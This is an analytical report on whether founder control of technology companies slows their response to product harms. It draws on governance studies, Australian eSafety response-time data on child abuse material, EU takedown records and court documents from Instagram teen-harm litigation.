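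Founders and large owners look better in studies of how often companies recall products than in studies of how quickly they do so. A University of Notre Dame team linked stock options to more frequent product safety problems (Wowak, 2015, *CEO stock option pay may increase product safety problems*). An option lets an executive buy shares later at a price fixed today, so he gains if the share price rises but loses little if it falls, which encourages risk-taking. The team studied 386 chief executives of large companies selling food, drugs and other FDA-regulated goods between 2004 and 2011. The founders among them had fewer recalls, possibly because they worried about their reputations or had a lot of stock to protect, according to Inverse's *Executives With Huge Pay Packages Preside Over More Product Recalls*.

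Kashmiri and Brower found a similar result for 116 large US companies over six years, according to the Smith School of Business' *Product-Harm Management, Before the Harm*. Companies with more family or managerial ownership emphasized product quality more and had fewer product-harm crises. The founding family made the most difference when one of its members was chair or chief executive.

However, a company may have few recalls because its products are safe or because it leaves faulty ones in use. Owners might also take more care before a product goes on sale but be more reluctant to admit a fault afterward, which would explain why their recalls are both fewer and slower. With an emerging harm on a social network, the reluctance would matter more than the care, because companies typically discover such harms after millions of people are already using the product.

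### Ratings of social conduct

Other studies use corporate social responsibility scores, which rate how a company treats its employees, its customers, the environment and the places where it operates. These studies examine voting control more directly than the recall studies do, but they do not measure how long companies took to act.

Forst, Chavez and colleagues (2021), in *Excess insider control and corporate social responsibility*, studied US companies with dual-class stock. Companies whose insiders had more control relative to their economic interest scored lower on social responsibility, though the association was weaker at companies with plenty of money. Scores were also lower where executives earned more. The researchers infer that entrenched insiders cut spending on others to protect their own benefits unless there is enough money for both.

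Their mechanism would probably be weak at Meta or Alphabet, which have had plenty of money for both. The result also came mainly from the ratings for employees and communities. A company can give generously to its home town and still be slow to fix a dangerous feature, so such a score is a weak measure of how quickly a company responds to harm.

In *CSR Performance*, Cullinan, Mahoney and Thorne (2020) found lower CSR scores at dual-class companies than at companies with one class of stock, and they conclude that accountability to outsiders encourages better conduct. Their main conclusion is that conduct is better where the holders of high-vote shares bear a smaller part of its cost, which fits the idea that safety changes cost a founder little when the founder's stake is small. But their summary of the results contradicts this by also describing scores as rising with the cost those holders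 bear. Until that is cleared up, the comparison between the two kinds of company is the more useful result.

Studies of founders themselves, as distinct from voting control, have mixed results. *Founder CEOs, personal incentives, and corporate social irresponsibility* (Zhong, Ren and Ren, 2022) found that, among privately controlled companies listed in China, those run by their founders behaved irresponsibly less often than others. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to founders seeing the company as part of themselves and wanting to protect its image and future. The difference was larger where the founder also chaired the board or owned more stock, and smaller where the founder was underpaid.

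*Entrepreneurs and Corporate Social Irresponsibility* (2024) starts from the same idea but reaches the opposite result. It argues that founders can identify with their companies so strongly that they come to see moral and social rules as obstacles, and so protect the company at other people's expense. Data on more than 4,000 firm-years (one company in one year) supported this prediction. A strong second-in-command reduced the effect.

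The papers may disagree because they used different samples or defined irresponsibility differently. Some conduct damages a company's image as soon as it becomes known, so founders who care about the image would avoid it. Hiding a problem protects the image for as long as the secret holds. Both papers' findings would make sense if founders were more careful about visible misconduct and less willing to disclose harms that outsiders had not yet noticed, but neither study tested this. The finding about the second-in-command is more practical, because an investor can check whether a founder has a senior colleague with real authority.

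### Job security and company value

If founder control affects safety by protecting a chief executive from dismissal, dual-class companies should keep their chief executives longer. Adams and Ferreira (2026) checked this in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, using 3,290 operating companies that listed in the United States between 2000 and 2025. The proportion listing with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Technology companies were no more likely than others to list this way until 2015, but have been much more likely since.

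Adams and Ferreira found that, over the ten years after listing, chief executives' expected tenure was 6.24 years at dual-class companies and 6.53 years at others, a difference that was not statistically significant. For founders who were chief executive at listing, expected tenure differed by about seven weeks between the two kinds of company. Founders stayed 1.12 years longer than hired chief executives, whatever the share structure. Adams and Ferreira also found hardly any difference in the size, formal independence or average age of boards. They used AI agents to help collect founders' names, and repeated the data work independently as a check.

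In *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) studied a narrower group that is closer to founder-controlled tech firms. They took all 79 US companies with venture capital backing that listed between 2002 and 2020 and gave insiders high-vote stock. They matched each to two companies with one class of stock and similar size, industry and listing date, and followed every chief executive until July 2025.

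| Chief executives at the time of listing | Dual-class (79) | One class (158) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time in the post | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Left because the company was sold or delisted | 16% | 32% |
| Resigned, or the board replaced them | 38% | 39% |
| Yearly chance of resigning or being replaced | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| Estimated share of departures due to poor performance | 66% | 59% |

Chief executives lasted longer at dual-class companies, but only because fewer of these companies were sold. Boards replaced them, or they resigned, about as often as at other companies. Aran and colleagues offer two explanations that don't depend on the protection extra votes give. Companies may give extra votes to executives they already consider indispensable, and companies that hope to find a buyer may prefer a single class of stock.

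These results weaken the claim that dual-class stock in general protects chief executives from dismissal. They are much less informative about founders like Zuckerberg, because only 11 of the 79 dual-class chief executives held a majority of the votes. On average, the 79 held about 26% and venture capital investors held 37%. Most of the sample would therefore fail the test for a founder-controlled firm, at least if only the chief executive's votes count. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 7-point gap in departures due to poor performance runs from −46 to +56 points. The analysis measures performance by shareholder returns, so it would miss a founder who kept the job after a harm that did not affect the share price.

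Much more research concerns the effect of dual-class stock on company value, usually measured by Tobin's *q*, the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets. Adams and Ferreira reviewed this research in 2008 and again in 2026, and judged it inconclusive both times. For example, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick studied US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002 and found that companies had lower values the more insiders' share of votes exceeded their share of equity. But the effect of votes nearly vanished when they tried to correct for companies choosing their own share structure. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the correction worked.

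Later researchers paid more attention to a company's age. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste matched 563 dual-class companies to similar companies with one class of stock. The dual-class companies had a *q* of 3.20 at the end of the year in which they listed, compared with 2.81 for the others, but from the seventh year they traded at a discount. Only companies run by founders younger than 49 had the early premium. In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019), Kim and Michaely followed 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015 and also found an early premium, of about 9%, which disappeared as the companies matured. Profit margins, productivity and innovation also worsened with age, relative to other companies.

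If safety followed the same course, we would expect founder-controlled companies to respond to product harms more slowly as they aged. Nobody has shown that they do, and share prices can't be used to test this because a harmful product can stay profitable.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Most of these studies compare companies that chose their form of control, and those companies may also differ in other ways. Suppose that social apps take 20 months to act on a harm and business software companies take 8, regardless of who controls them. If 80% of founder-controlled firms and 20% of conventionally governed ones make social apps, the founder-controlled firms will average 17.6 months and the others 10.4. Founder control would appear to add about seven months of delay even though it had no effect.

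Matching companies by industry can remove that error only if each industry contains both kinds of company, and large new technology companies are almost all of one kind. Adams and Ferreira report that dual-class companies accounted for close to 95% of the market value of technology listings from 2020 to 2022, and again in 2025.

The effect of having a founder in charge is also hard to separate from the effect of extra votes. At listing, 47% of dual-class companies had a founder as chief executive, compared with 38% of the others, and the gap was wider in technology. Most founder-led companies nonetheless listed with one class of stock, so researchers can in principle separate the two effects. Tenure was related to having a founder in charge but not to extra votes. The studies of irresponsible conduct examine only founders, and the studies of responsibility scores examine only votes, so either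 group may be attributing to one factor an effect of the other.

The effect of a company's age is even harder to isolate, because other things change as a company gets older. In the sample that Cremers and colleagues used, insiders' average equity stake fell from 44% to 34% over the first eight years, while the wedge grew from 15 to 23 points. Founders also got older, and products became more widely used. Any of these changes could explain a slower response in year eight.

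The label "dual-class" covers very different companies. In the 1990s, it typically meant a family business, often in the media. Anderson and colleagues found that a founding family held the high-vote shares at 89% of dual-class companies in a broad US stock index between 2001 and 2017. *Revisiting Family Firms*, by Parise, shows that share ownership does not reliably identify companies with a large family presence. When Parise instead counted family links among senior colleagues, family-run companies resembled mature businesses with modest valuations, while founder-run companies resembled fast-growing ones. An average for all dual-class companies since 1995 therefore combines family-owned newspapers with software start-ups.

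Comparing each company with itself over time would avoid many of these problems, as it did in the research on women directors, but share structures rarely change. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues studied merged their share classes within nine years of listing, and those companies chose when to do it.

Belgium's parliament abolished dual-class stock in 1934, and Moortgat and colleagues studied how share prices responded. Investors welcomed abolition at companies that had adopted unequal votes after they were founded, but reacted slightly negatively at companies that had started out with them. Because the law applied to every company, this is among the better evidence that the effect of extra votes depends on when and why a company adopted them. But it concerns share prices in the 1930s, and there has been no comparable test of the effect on product safety.

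### No comparable study of platforms

No published large-sample study appears to compare how quickly platform companies respond to harms depending on who controls them. The nearest work classifies the companies by how they are controlled. DSA Observatory's *Shareholder Control and the New Politics of Platform Regulation* (2026) places Alphabet in an intermediate position, because its founders' control is concentrated but neither founder dominates it as Zuckerberg dominates Meta.

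*From Murdoch to Musk* describes Meta and X as far more subject to one person's will than ByteDance, Apple or Microsoft, and somewhat more than Google, Reddit or Bluesky. To connect ownership with conduct, it cites insiders' accounts of Zuckerberg and Elon Musk using content rules for their own political ends, and it calls for sustained comparative research on how far the pattern extends. It groups ByteDance with Apple and Microsoft, but according to press reports, ByteDance's founder has most of the votes. Two researchers with the same data on response times could therefore reach different conclusions just because they classified ByteDance differently.

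Such a study would also have very few companies to compare. Darby and colleagues had 50 device makers with an average of 43 recalls each, and Aran and colleagues could not estimate some differences precisely even with 237 companies. Only about ten large platforms exist, and each has faced a handful of harms serious enough to compare. Device makers report when they became aware of the problem behind each recall, while platforms generally report nothing equivalent when they change a feature to make it safer.

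## Comparing response times that companies report to regulators

Australia requires platforms to disclose information similar to what device makers report to the FDA. Since 2022, its online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, has used legal notices to ask companies how long they take to deal with reports of child sexual abuse on their services. This harm suits a comparison because the material is illegal almost everywhere and no company disputes that it does damage, so a founder's private opinions should matter less than they would for a contested harm such as addictive design.

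The reported figures measure the time between a report about one user or image and a moderator's decision on it, not the time between learning of a harm and changing the product. A company could answer every report within minutes and still keep a feature that lets strangers find children. Response times depend largely on how many moderators the company employs and how it sorts their work, but senior managers set the moderation budget.

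### What companies told the Australian regulator

In August 2022, eSafety sent its first notices to seven companies, which had 28 days to answer or risk fines of up to A$550,000 a day. In its *World-first report shows leading tech companies are not doing enough*, average response times ranged from four minutes at Snap to two days at Microsoft, or 19 days when a report to Microsoft needed a second review.

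A second round covered Google, X (formerly Twitter), TikTok, Discord and Amazon's Twitch. According to eSafety's summary of the answers (Medianet, 2023), TikTok and Twitch reported response times of a few minutes, while Google and X gave none. eSafety formally warned Google for giving vague answers. X had left some boxes blank, and eSafety issued it an infringement notice for A$610,500, according to eSafety's *Responses to transparency notices*. X did not pay, and both sides went to court.

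In July 2024 eSafety ordered eight companies to report every six months for two years. The table combines their answers with those eSafety published in March 2025 from a separate inquiry into terrorist and violent extremist material. Companies that run several services reported a time for each.

| Period and harm | Company | Control | Time to respond to a user's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, child sexual abuse | Snap | Founder-controlled | 4 minutes |
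| | Microsoft | Conventionally governed | 2 days; 19 days with a second review |
| 2023, child sexual abuse | ByteDance (TikTok) | Probably founder-controlled | 5 minutes for public posts |
| | Amazon (Twitch) | Conventionally governed | 8 minutes |
| | Discord | Private, not classified | 13 hours for direct messages |
| | Google | Founder-controlled, jointly | No figure |
| | X | Owned by Elon Musk | No figure |
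| Second half of 2024, child sexual abuse | Snap | Founder-controlled | 1 h 30 min |
| | Meta | Founder-controlled | Threads 33 min; Messenger 8 h 19 min; Instagram 8 h 58 min; Facebook 11 h 46 min; WhatsApp Channels 16 h 20 min; WhatsApp messages 27 h 1 min |
| | Google | Founder-controlled, jointly | Drive 7 h 12 min; YouTube no figure |
| | Microsoft | Conventionally governed | Xbox 1 h 8 min; Teams 1 h 41 min; Skype 1 h 49 min; OneDrive 2 h 32 min; Outlook 6 h 21 min |
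| | Discord | Private, not classified | 58 min |
| | Apple | Conventionally governed | No figure |
| First half of 2025, child sexual abuse | Snap | Founder-controlled | 11 min |
| April 2023 to February 2024, terrorism | Telegram | Private, owned by its founder | 18 hours for chats |
| | Meta | Founder-controlled | WhatsApp 1 day; Threads 2.5 days |
| | Reddit | Private until March 2024 | 1.3 days |
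| | X | Owned by Elon Musk | No answer; X challenged the notice |

The times for the second half of 2024 come from eSafety's *The first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) and are worldwide medians for reports that human moderators reviewed. The table omits Google Chat and Google Meet, which received one report each. The Meet report took more than 99 hours, and Google said the case was unusually complex.

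Apple and YouTube could not say how long they took to respond because they weren't tracking it, according to eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*. Google said that it detected 99% of the abuse material on YouTube itself and removed most of that within minutes of an automated flag, but it had no data ready to show a median time. Apple is conventionally governed and Google is founder-controlled, so the failure to track response times was not limited to either type of company.

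### Differences in how companies kept time

Each company chose its own way of measuring response time, and WhatsApp's method accounts for most of the time it reported. WhatsApp does not link its enforcement actions to particular user reports, so it assumed that a report could wait up to 24 hours before reaching the queue for human review, and added the full 24 hours to the time spent after that. Without the added 24 hours, its median is about three hours. The true median lies somewhere between 3 and 27 hours, which could place WhatsApp near OneDrive or at the bottom of the table.

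The other companies' measures differ less. Snap stops timing when a moderator makes a decision, while Discord stops when it takes an action such as banning the user. Meta counts all reports under its policy on child exploitation and nudity, which covers some material outside eSafety's definition. The 2022 release described its figures as averages, and the questions changed between rounds, so eSafety treats comparisons over time only as a guide.

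The services also receive very different numbers of reports. Facebook received 6.7 million in six months, or about 25 a minute, while Outlook received 74, or one every two and a half days. With so few reports, Outlook could respond quickly without much of a system, and a single hard case could shift its median. But high volume does not excuse every slow response. Snapchat received almost 1.4 million reports and answered them six times faster than Instagram, which received 2.1 million.

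A median also doesn't show how long the slowest half of cases took. If Microsoft's 19-day second reviews made up a small share of reports, they would not change its median, even though a wrong first decision in one of those cases could leave a child in danger for weeks. None of these figures shows whether the decisions were correct.

### No stable order by type of control

In 2022, the founder-controlled firm reported a response time several hundred times shorter than the other firm's. In 2023, the reported times for TikTok and Twitch, the two most similar products, were only three minutes apart. Both show video to large young audiences, and they answered the same regulator in the same round.

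In the second half of 2024, the conventionally governed services in the table generally had shorter response times than the founder-controlled ones, but the difference could be due to chance. The typical founder-controlled service took about 8 hours 39 minutes, and the typical conventionally governed one took 1 hour 49 minutes. If each of the eight founder-controlled services is paired with each of the five others, the conventionally governed service was faster in 31 of 40 pairs. Even if the services were independent of each other, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight.

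The pairs are not independent, because Microsoft owns all five conventionally governed services and Meta owns six of the eight founder-controlled ones. The comparison is effectively between Microsoft and three founder-controlled companies. Without Meta, Microsoft's services were faster in 6 of 10 pairs, which is close to even. Snap was faster than most Microsoft services, which were faster than Google Drive and most Meta services.

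The order reverses if the clock starts when software flags something suspicious instead of when a user complains. eSafety asked companies for both times. Snapchat's moderators took 3 minutes to deal with an automated flag, Google Drive's took 18 minutes and Instagram's took 1 hour 8 minutes. Microsoft took more than nine hours on every service except Xbox, and Apple's email service was slowest at 16 hours 24 minutes. On this measure, the founder-controlled service was faster in 38 of 48 pairs. Response times from the same companies, for the same harm and the same six months, can therefore support opposite conclusions about founder control, depending on when the clock starts.

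Comparing responses to a different harm has a similar effect. Threads was the fastest service to respond to reports of child abuse, at 33 minutes, and the slowest to respond to reports of terrorism, at two and a half days. The two figures come from different periods, and Threads was new during the first, but Mark Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout. The difference between the two Threads figures is larger than almost any gap between companies in the table.

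This evidence doesn't rule out an effect of founder control. Apple gave no figure for user reports and Amazon appeared only in 2023, so Microsoft is the only conventionally governed company in the most detailed data. That is too little evidence to detect a modest difference. A large difference would have to hold up when response time is measured differently, and the one found here did not.

### Companies that sped up under the regulator's attention

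Snap's reported response time rose from 4 minutes in 2022 to 90 minutes in late 2024, then fell to 11 minutes in the first half of 2025, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*. The founders' voting control did not change in those years, so it cannot explain the rise or the fall. Part of the rise may come from changes to the questions.

The fall looks more solid because the time that abuse material stayed available on Snapchat also dropped, from 3 hours 21 minutes to 18 minutes. Snap's separate figure for Australia, which measures the time from detection to final action on child sexual exploitation, fell from 55 minutes in the second half of 2024 to 5 minutes in the following six months. Both sets of numbers come from the company, but they use different definitions and both fell.

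Microsoft's response times to user reports also fell between 2022 and late 2024, from three days to 1 hour 41 minutes on Teams, from 24 hours to 1 hour 8 minutes on Xbox, from a day and a half to 2 hours 32 minutes on OneDrive, and from three days to under two hours on Skype.

A founder-controlled firm and a conventionally governed one both responded much faster after a regulator began asking for their response times. Snap improved after the July 2024 notice but before eSafety published Snap's 90-minute figure in August 2025, so having to calculate the time may have mattered as much as the publicity. However, there is no control group, and both companies may have been buying better moderation software anyway.

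Companies know that eSafety will publish these median response times, and they can lower a median by putting moderators on the easy cases first. Times reported when a regulator is measuring one particular thing are therefore a poor guide to how the same companies treat harms that nobody has asked about.

### Which services look for abuse material

Responding quickly to user reports helps only when someone reports the abuse. Much of this material circulates among people who want it, so companies also have to search for it. The standard tool for finding known material is hash matching, which turns an image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that investigators have already confirmed as abuse. Finding new material is harder because software has to judge images and videos that nobody has classified before.

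eSafety's *Snapshot of the first regular report on child sexual exploitation and abuse* (2025) lists gaps in hash matching at several companies in the second half of 2024. Apple did not use it on images or videos in iCloud. Microsoft developed PhotoDNA, one of the best-known matching tools, but did not scan files that people merely stored in OneDrive. Google did not check videos in Gmail or Google Chat, and Discord did not check videos at all. Outside encrypted services, eSafety listed no such gap for Meta or Snap.

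The pattern for new material was similar. Apple did not look for it in iCloud, and Microsoft did not look for it in OneDrive or Outlook. Google searched Drive only after marking an account as suspicious, and Snap searched private chats only when a user reported them. On these measures the founder-controlled social networks did better than Apple and Microsoft. A likely reason is the type of product, since customers regard a storage service as private, unlike a public feed.

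End-to-end encryption complicates the comparison. Only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company cannot scan it on its own computers. Apple and Google worked on software that runs on the user's phone and warns about nude images in private messages. Meta, Snap and WhatsApp told eSafety that they had done no work on detecting known abuse material in the end-to-end encrypted parts of their services. Their advantage in scanning was therefore limited to the parts without end-to-end encryption, where scanning was easiest.

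The gaps can be used to measure something closer to the response time that matters for judging founder control. eSafety made several of them public in December 2022 and October 2023, which gives a common starting date, and its later reports indicate roughly when each company acted.

| Gap | Company and control | eSafety reported it | Company closed it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search for live abuse in Teams video calls | Microsoft, conventional | December 2022 | Second half of 2025 | 31 to 36 |
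| No search for live abuse in FaceTime calls | Apple, conventional | December 2022 | Still open at end of 2025 | 36, unfinished |
| No scan of files stored in OneDrive | Microsoft, conventional | December 2022 | First half of 2025, newly stored files | 25 to 30 |
| No scan of files stored in iCloud | Apple, conventional | December 2022 | Still open at end of 2024 | 24, unfinished |
| No search for new material on Snapchat | Snap, founder-controlled | December 2022 | By end of 2024, outside private chats | 24 or less |
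| No scan for known videos in Gmail and Chat | Google, founder-controlled jointly | October 2023 | Second half of 2025 | 21 to 26 |
| No scan for known videos on Discord | Discord, not classified | October 2023 | First half of 2025, limited | 15 to 20 |

Founder-controlled firms did somewhat better in this comparison, but some fixes were harder than others. Software for detecting abuse during live calls barely existed, and eSafety noted that only Microsoft was using it by the end of 2025. Google, Meta, Snap and Discord still did not check video calls for abuse. If the table included their video calls alongside Apple's, founder-controlled firms would also have several unfinished cases.

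The order in which companies acted goes against the prediction drawn from Pacces, that founder-controlled companies lead on untested protections and lag on proven ones. A conventionally governed company was first with the untested tool, and Apple and Microsoft were slow to apply hash matching, which had been in use for years. Two technologies are too few to reject the theory, but they give it no support. The order fits better with the prediction that both groups move slowly until outsiders pressure them.

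### What a count of abuse reports can mean

Companies in the United States must report apparent child abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes the reports to police. The law does not require companies to search for this material. NCMEC received 20.5 million reports in 2024, containing 62.9 million images, videos and other files. NCMEC had not seen 44% of the images before, so software that looks only for known material would have missed them.

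People often rank companies' safety by the number of reports each one sends. Suppose one service holds 10,000 child abuse images and finds 90% of them, while another holds 100,000 and finds 5%. The first sends 9,000 reports and the second 5,000, so the service with a tenth of the abuse looks almost twice as bad. If the first service then encrypts its messages and finds only 10%, its count falls to 1,000, although children are no safer.

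NCMEC attributes part of a recent fall in reports to end-to-end encryption. Since 2022, Google Messages, Facebook Messenger and Discord's calls have become end-to-end encrypted. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would remove the encryption option from Instagram's private messages that May, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*. If the number of reports from Instagram rises afterwards, better detection would be a more likely cause than a sudden increase in abuse.

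Counts of user complaints have the same ambiguity. In the second half of 2024, Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and Threads together received almost 8.9 million of the 11.5 million user reports in eSafety's data. eSafety cautioned that this could reflect more users or an easier reporting button. In the second half of 2025, Google received no reports of child abuse from Google Messages users worldwide, and eSafety described the app's reporting form as lengthy and complicated. A founder or board could lower the count by making it harder to complain.

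### Time online in the European Union

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a record in a public database each time they remove or restrict something a user posted. Each record includes the dates of the post and the decision, so the records cover the period before anyone complained, which eSafety's main figures leave out.

Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, studied posts that five platforms removed in 2024 and labeled as illegal. They fitted a curve in which the share of posts still online after *t* days is *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is the average time to removal. They estimated *τ* at 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. By these estimates, fewer than 1% of the illegal posts that TikTok eventually removed would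 still be up after 30 days, compared with 90% of YouTube's. The estimates are optimistic, because more posts stayed up for a very long time than the curve predicts.

Four of the five platforms are founder-controlled, and TikTok probably is too. LinkedIn, which belongs to Microsoft, filed too few records of illegal content to include. The data therefore don't allow a comparison between founder-controlled and conventionally governed companies, though they do show how much response times can differ among founder-controlled platforms. If response times differed less among conventionally governed companies, that would fit the idea that founders' private motives drive response times.

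Much of the difference in delays between YouTube and TikTok comes from the kind of material involved. Copyright complaints made up 92% of YouTube's records. For hate speech alone, the average delays were similar, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok. But TikTok was much faster on child endangerment, with an average delay of 1 day compared with 88 on YouTube.

Most platforms say they act within a day of being notified, and Truong and colleagues infer that much of the delay comes before anyone has noticed the post. In their simulation of how posts spread, removing illegal content within an average of about nine hours of posting reduced its spread by at least 95%. Removing it after an average of more than about 46 days was almost no better than never removing it. This suggests that Snap's cut in response time from 90 to 11 minutes did less to limit exposure than finding the material sooner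 would, although every minute matters for a child in immediate danger.

Detection methods seem to explain more of the differences in response times than ownership does. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found longer delays at platforms that rely on people to spot illegal content, such as Pinterest, than at those that use software, with YouTube as the exception. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) found that TikTok made 89% of its decisions on the day the content was posted.

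Searching harder can also make a company look slower. Facebook told eSafety that abuse material had been available for a median of 162 days before removal, compared with one minute on Instagram. Meta explained that its figures included sweeps through posts more than seven years old. Removing old images raises the median, so a company that never checked its archive would report a shorter time.

The European records are also unreliable. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the database with the summary reports that eight platforms published for the second half of 2025. In its summary, YouTube reported about 30 million removals and other actions against users' posts on its own initiative, but the database held 170,000. LinkedIn reported 4 million, but the database held 150,000. All eight platforms' data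 had problems with consistency or completeness, regardless of who controlled the platform.

Of the eight platforms, X had the strangest records. It filed almost nothing for the first 56 days, then reported that it had handled nearly every case without automation and on the day the content was posted. Trujillo and colleagues consider that implausible, yet a ranking based on the delays in the database entries would still show X as the fastest platform or close to it.

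## Tracing one response from internal records: teenagers on Instagram

Regulators mostly see the figures that companies choose to count, but a court can order a company to hand over its emails, research and presentations. US states, school districts and families have obtained many such documents from Meta in lawsuits over harm to teenagers on Instagram. These documents let an outsider date each stage of a response and sometimes identify who made the decision. Events outside the company just before each change also matter, because a company that acts shortly before a trial may be reacting to it.

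### Documents that one side selected

Most of the quotations that reached the press come from filings by Meta's opponents. The school districts suing Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube cited hundreds of internal exhibits in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), often quoting only a line or two from each. One employee wrote that "we literally are optimizing teens feeds for engagement", but the brief does not give the writer's job or the rest of the conversation. Meta told Politico that the plaintiffs had picked quotations to create a misleading picture (*Court filing alleges staff at social media giants compared their platforms*, 2025).

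Selective quotation doesn't change the date of an email or who received it. Meta's expert on algorithms agreed under questioning that the company's ranking systems optimize for engagement, so that point doesn't depend on an employee's complaint. Inferences about motive are weaker, particularly where the plaintiffs supply the motive themselves.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases and saw evidence from both sides, refused in June 2026 to end the states' case without a trial (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Meta had argued that the standard diagnostic manuals do not list social media addiction, and that some employees' beliefs do not prove what its executives knew. The judge found enough evidence on both points for a jury to decide. At that stage a court must read the evidence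 in favor of the party resisting the motion, here the states, so the ruling does not establish that Instagram is addictive. It does record that Mark Zuckerberg agreed under oath that Meta knew "problematic use" was a real issue for a meaningful portion of its users.

The selection of records can also favor Meta, because a company may withhold confidential exchanges with its lawyers. The same judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

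### The veto on cosmetic-surgery filters

Some Instagram filters alter a photo or video to imitate the results of cosmetic surgery. Instagram had a temporary ban on these filters in late 2019 and early 2020 while executives decided on a permanent policy. Massachusetts' *Complaint and Jury Demand*, filed in 2023, quotes the emails that followed.

In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, Meta's vice president of product design, asked senior colleagues, including Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, to support a permanent ban on the filters. She cited mental health experts' concerns about young people and women. Everyone who answered agreed, until Andrew Bosworth, now chief technology officer, wrote that he had mentioned the idea to Zuckerberg, who questioned whether the filters did real harm. Stewart replied with a page summarizing the research. Karina Newton, Instagram's head of policy, wrote that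 teenage girls were by far the main users of the filters and that outside experts were nearly unanimous about the harm. Vishal Shah, a product vice president at Instagram, also favored a ban, though he recognized it would affect usage figures.

Staff scheduled a meeting with Zuckerberg for 2 April 2020 and circulated a briefing paper on their consultation with 21 independent experts. Zuckerberg canceled the meeting the day before, according to Fortune (2023). That same day he rejected the permanent ban by email and told staff to relax or lift the temporary one. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen no data suggesting they were harmful. Stewart answered that she would support the decision but did not think it was "the right call given the risks".

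Zuckerberg defended the decision before a Los Angeles jury in February 2026, testifying that there was too little evidence of harm and that he set a high bar for restricting expression (Education Week, 2026). The plaintiff's lawyer replied that all 18 experts Meta consulted had raised concerns, though the briefing paper counted 21. Zuckerberg called a complete ban "paternalistic" and described the final policy as a compromise under which other people could make the filters but Meta would not (Fortune, 2026). In August 2026 a Tennessee jury saw emails in which several executives opposed the filters and planned to confront him, according to MLex's *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee jury hears*.

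The dispute was partly about what counts as evidence. The experts had given their professional judgment, not measurements of how many girls the filters hurt or how badly, so someone who wanted an experiment could honestly say he had seen no data. But evidence of an emerging harm is incomplete by definition, and Zuckerberg decided without the meeting at which staff would have presented theirs. Plaintiffs also questioned him about a study that Facebook commissioned from the University of Chicago, which suggested that beauty filters harm teenage girls' mental health, according to California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial*. If researchers finished the study after April 2020, it is relevant to why he kept the policy but not to why he adopted it.

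### Proposals that stalled without a recorded veto

The failure of other proposals is harder to attribute. Instagram shows how many people "liked" a post, and Meta's researchers concluded that seeing high counts led users, especially teenagers, to compare themselves unfavorably with others. The company tested two remedies under the name Project Daisy. One hid the counts on everyone's posts except the user's own. The other kept them visible on the posts of some widely followed accounts and hid the rest. Both reduced unfavorable comparison, and the first worked better.

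In October 2020 the researchers recommended launching Daisy. Meta declined to make it the default and in May 2021 offered it as an optional setting instead. According to an internal document from August 2021, 0.72% of users hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when it was already on, nearly 50 times as many. Meta said publicly that Daisy had been less effective than it hoped. Commonwealth of Massachusetts cites internal references to "non-trivial revenue impacts" and blames top executives, but its account of Daisy does not identify Zuckerberg as the person who made the decision.

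Requests for staff and money also failed. In April 2019 Meta's vice president of research emailed Zuckerberg to propose spending on well-being, citing growing evidence that Facebook's average net effect on well-being was "slightly negative". According to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General, the leadership team declined to fund the plan. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for more well-being staff. He asked again in November, then scaled the request back. The finance executive Susan Li replied that staffing was too constrained. Around the same time, an employee wrote that the company had made progress on research but that its "biggest gap" was getting the findings into product plans.

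The internal record on compulsive use is even longer. A June 2018 presentation on Facebook "addiction" proposed sending fewer notifications. In August 2018 Meta released a Daily Limit tool, which showed users a reminder they could dismiss. A 2019 internal study called addiction "common" on Instagram, especially among older teenage girls. The states claimed that the time tools were a publicity exercise, and the judge cited internal documents that supported this claim, including one suggesting that some later tools did little to change behavior.

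Instagram also lost users because of compulsive use. In a 2023 internal presentation, 56% of the teenagers surveyed said they found it hard to manage their time on social media, and those whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. Any company planning far enough ahead would therefore have had a commercial reason to limit use, even if the limits reduced advertising revenue at first.

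### Arturo Béjar's warning and the size of the harm

Arturo Béjar led engineering work on user safety at Facebook until 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant on well-being at Instagram. On 5 October 2021 he wrote to Zuckerberg, Mosseri and two other senior executives. He argued that Meta judged safety by how often posts broke its rules, but that users had many harmful experiences the rules did not cover. He cited a large survey that asked users about their experiences in the previous seven days. About 13% of respondents aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances.

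Béjar told a US Senate subcommittee in November 2023 that Zuckerberg never replied to his email. Meta responded that surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking posts measure different things, and that it acted on both. The email is strong evidence of what information senior executives had in October 2021. Béjar sent it on the day that another former employee, Frances Haugen, testified to the Senate about Instagram research she had taken from the company, so the subject was already public.

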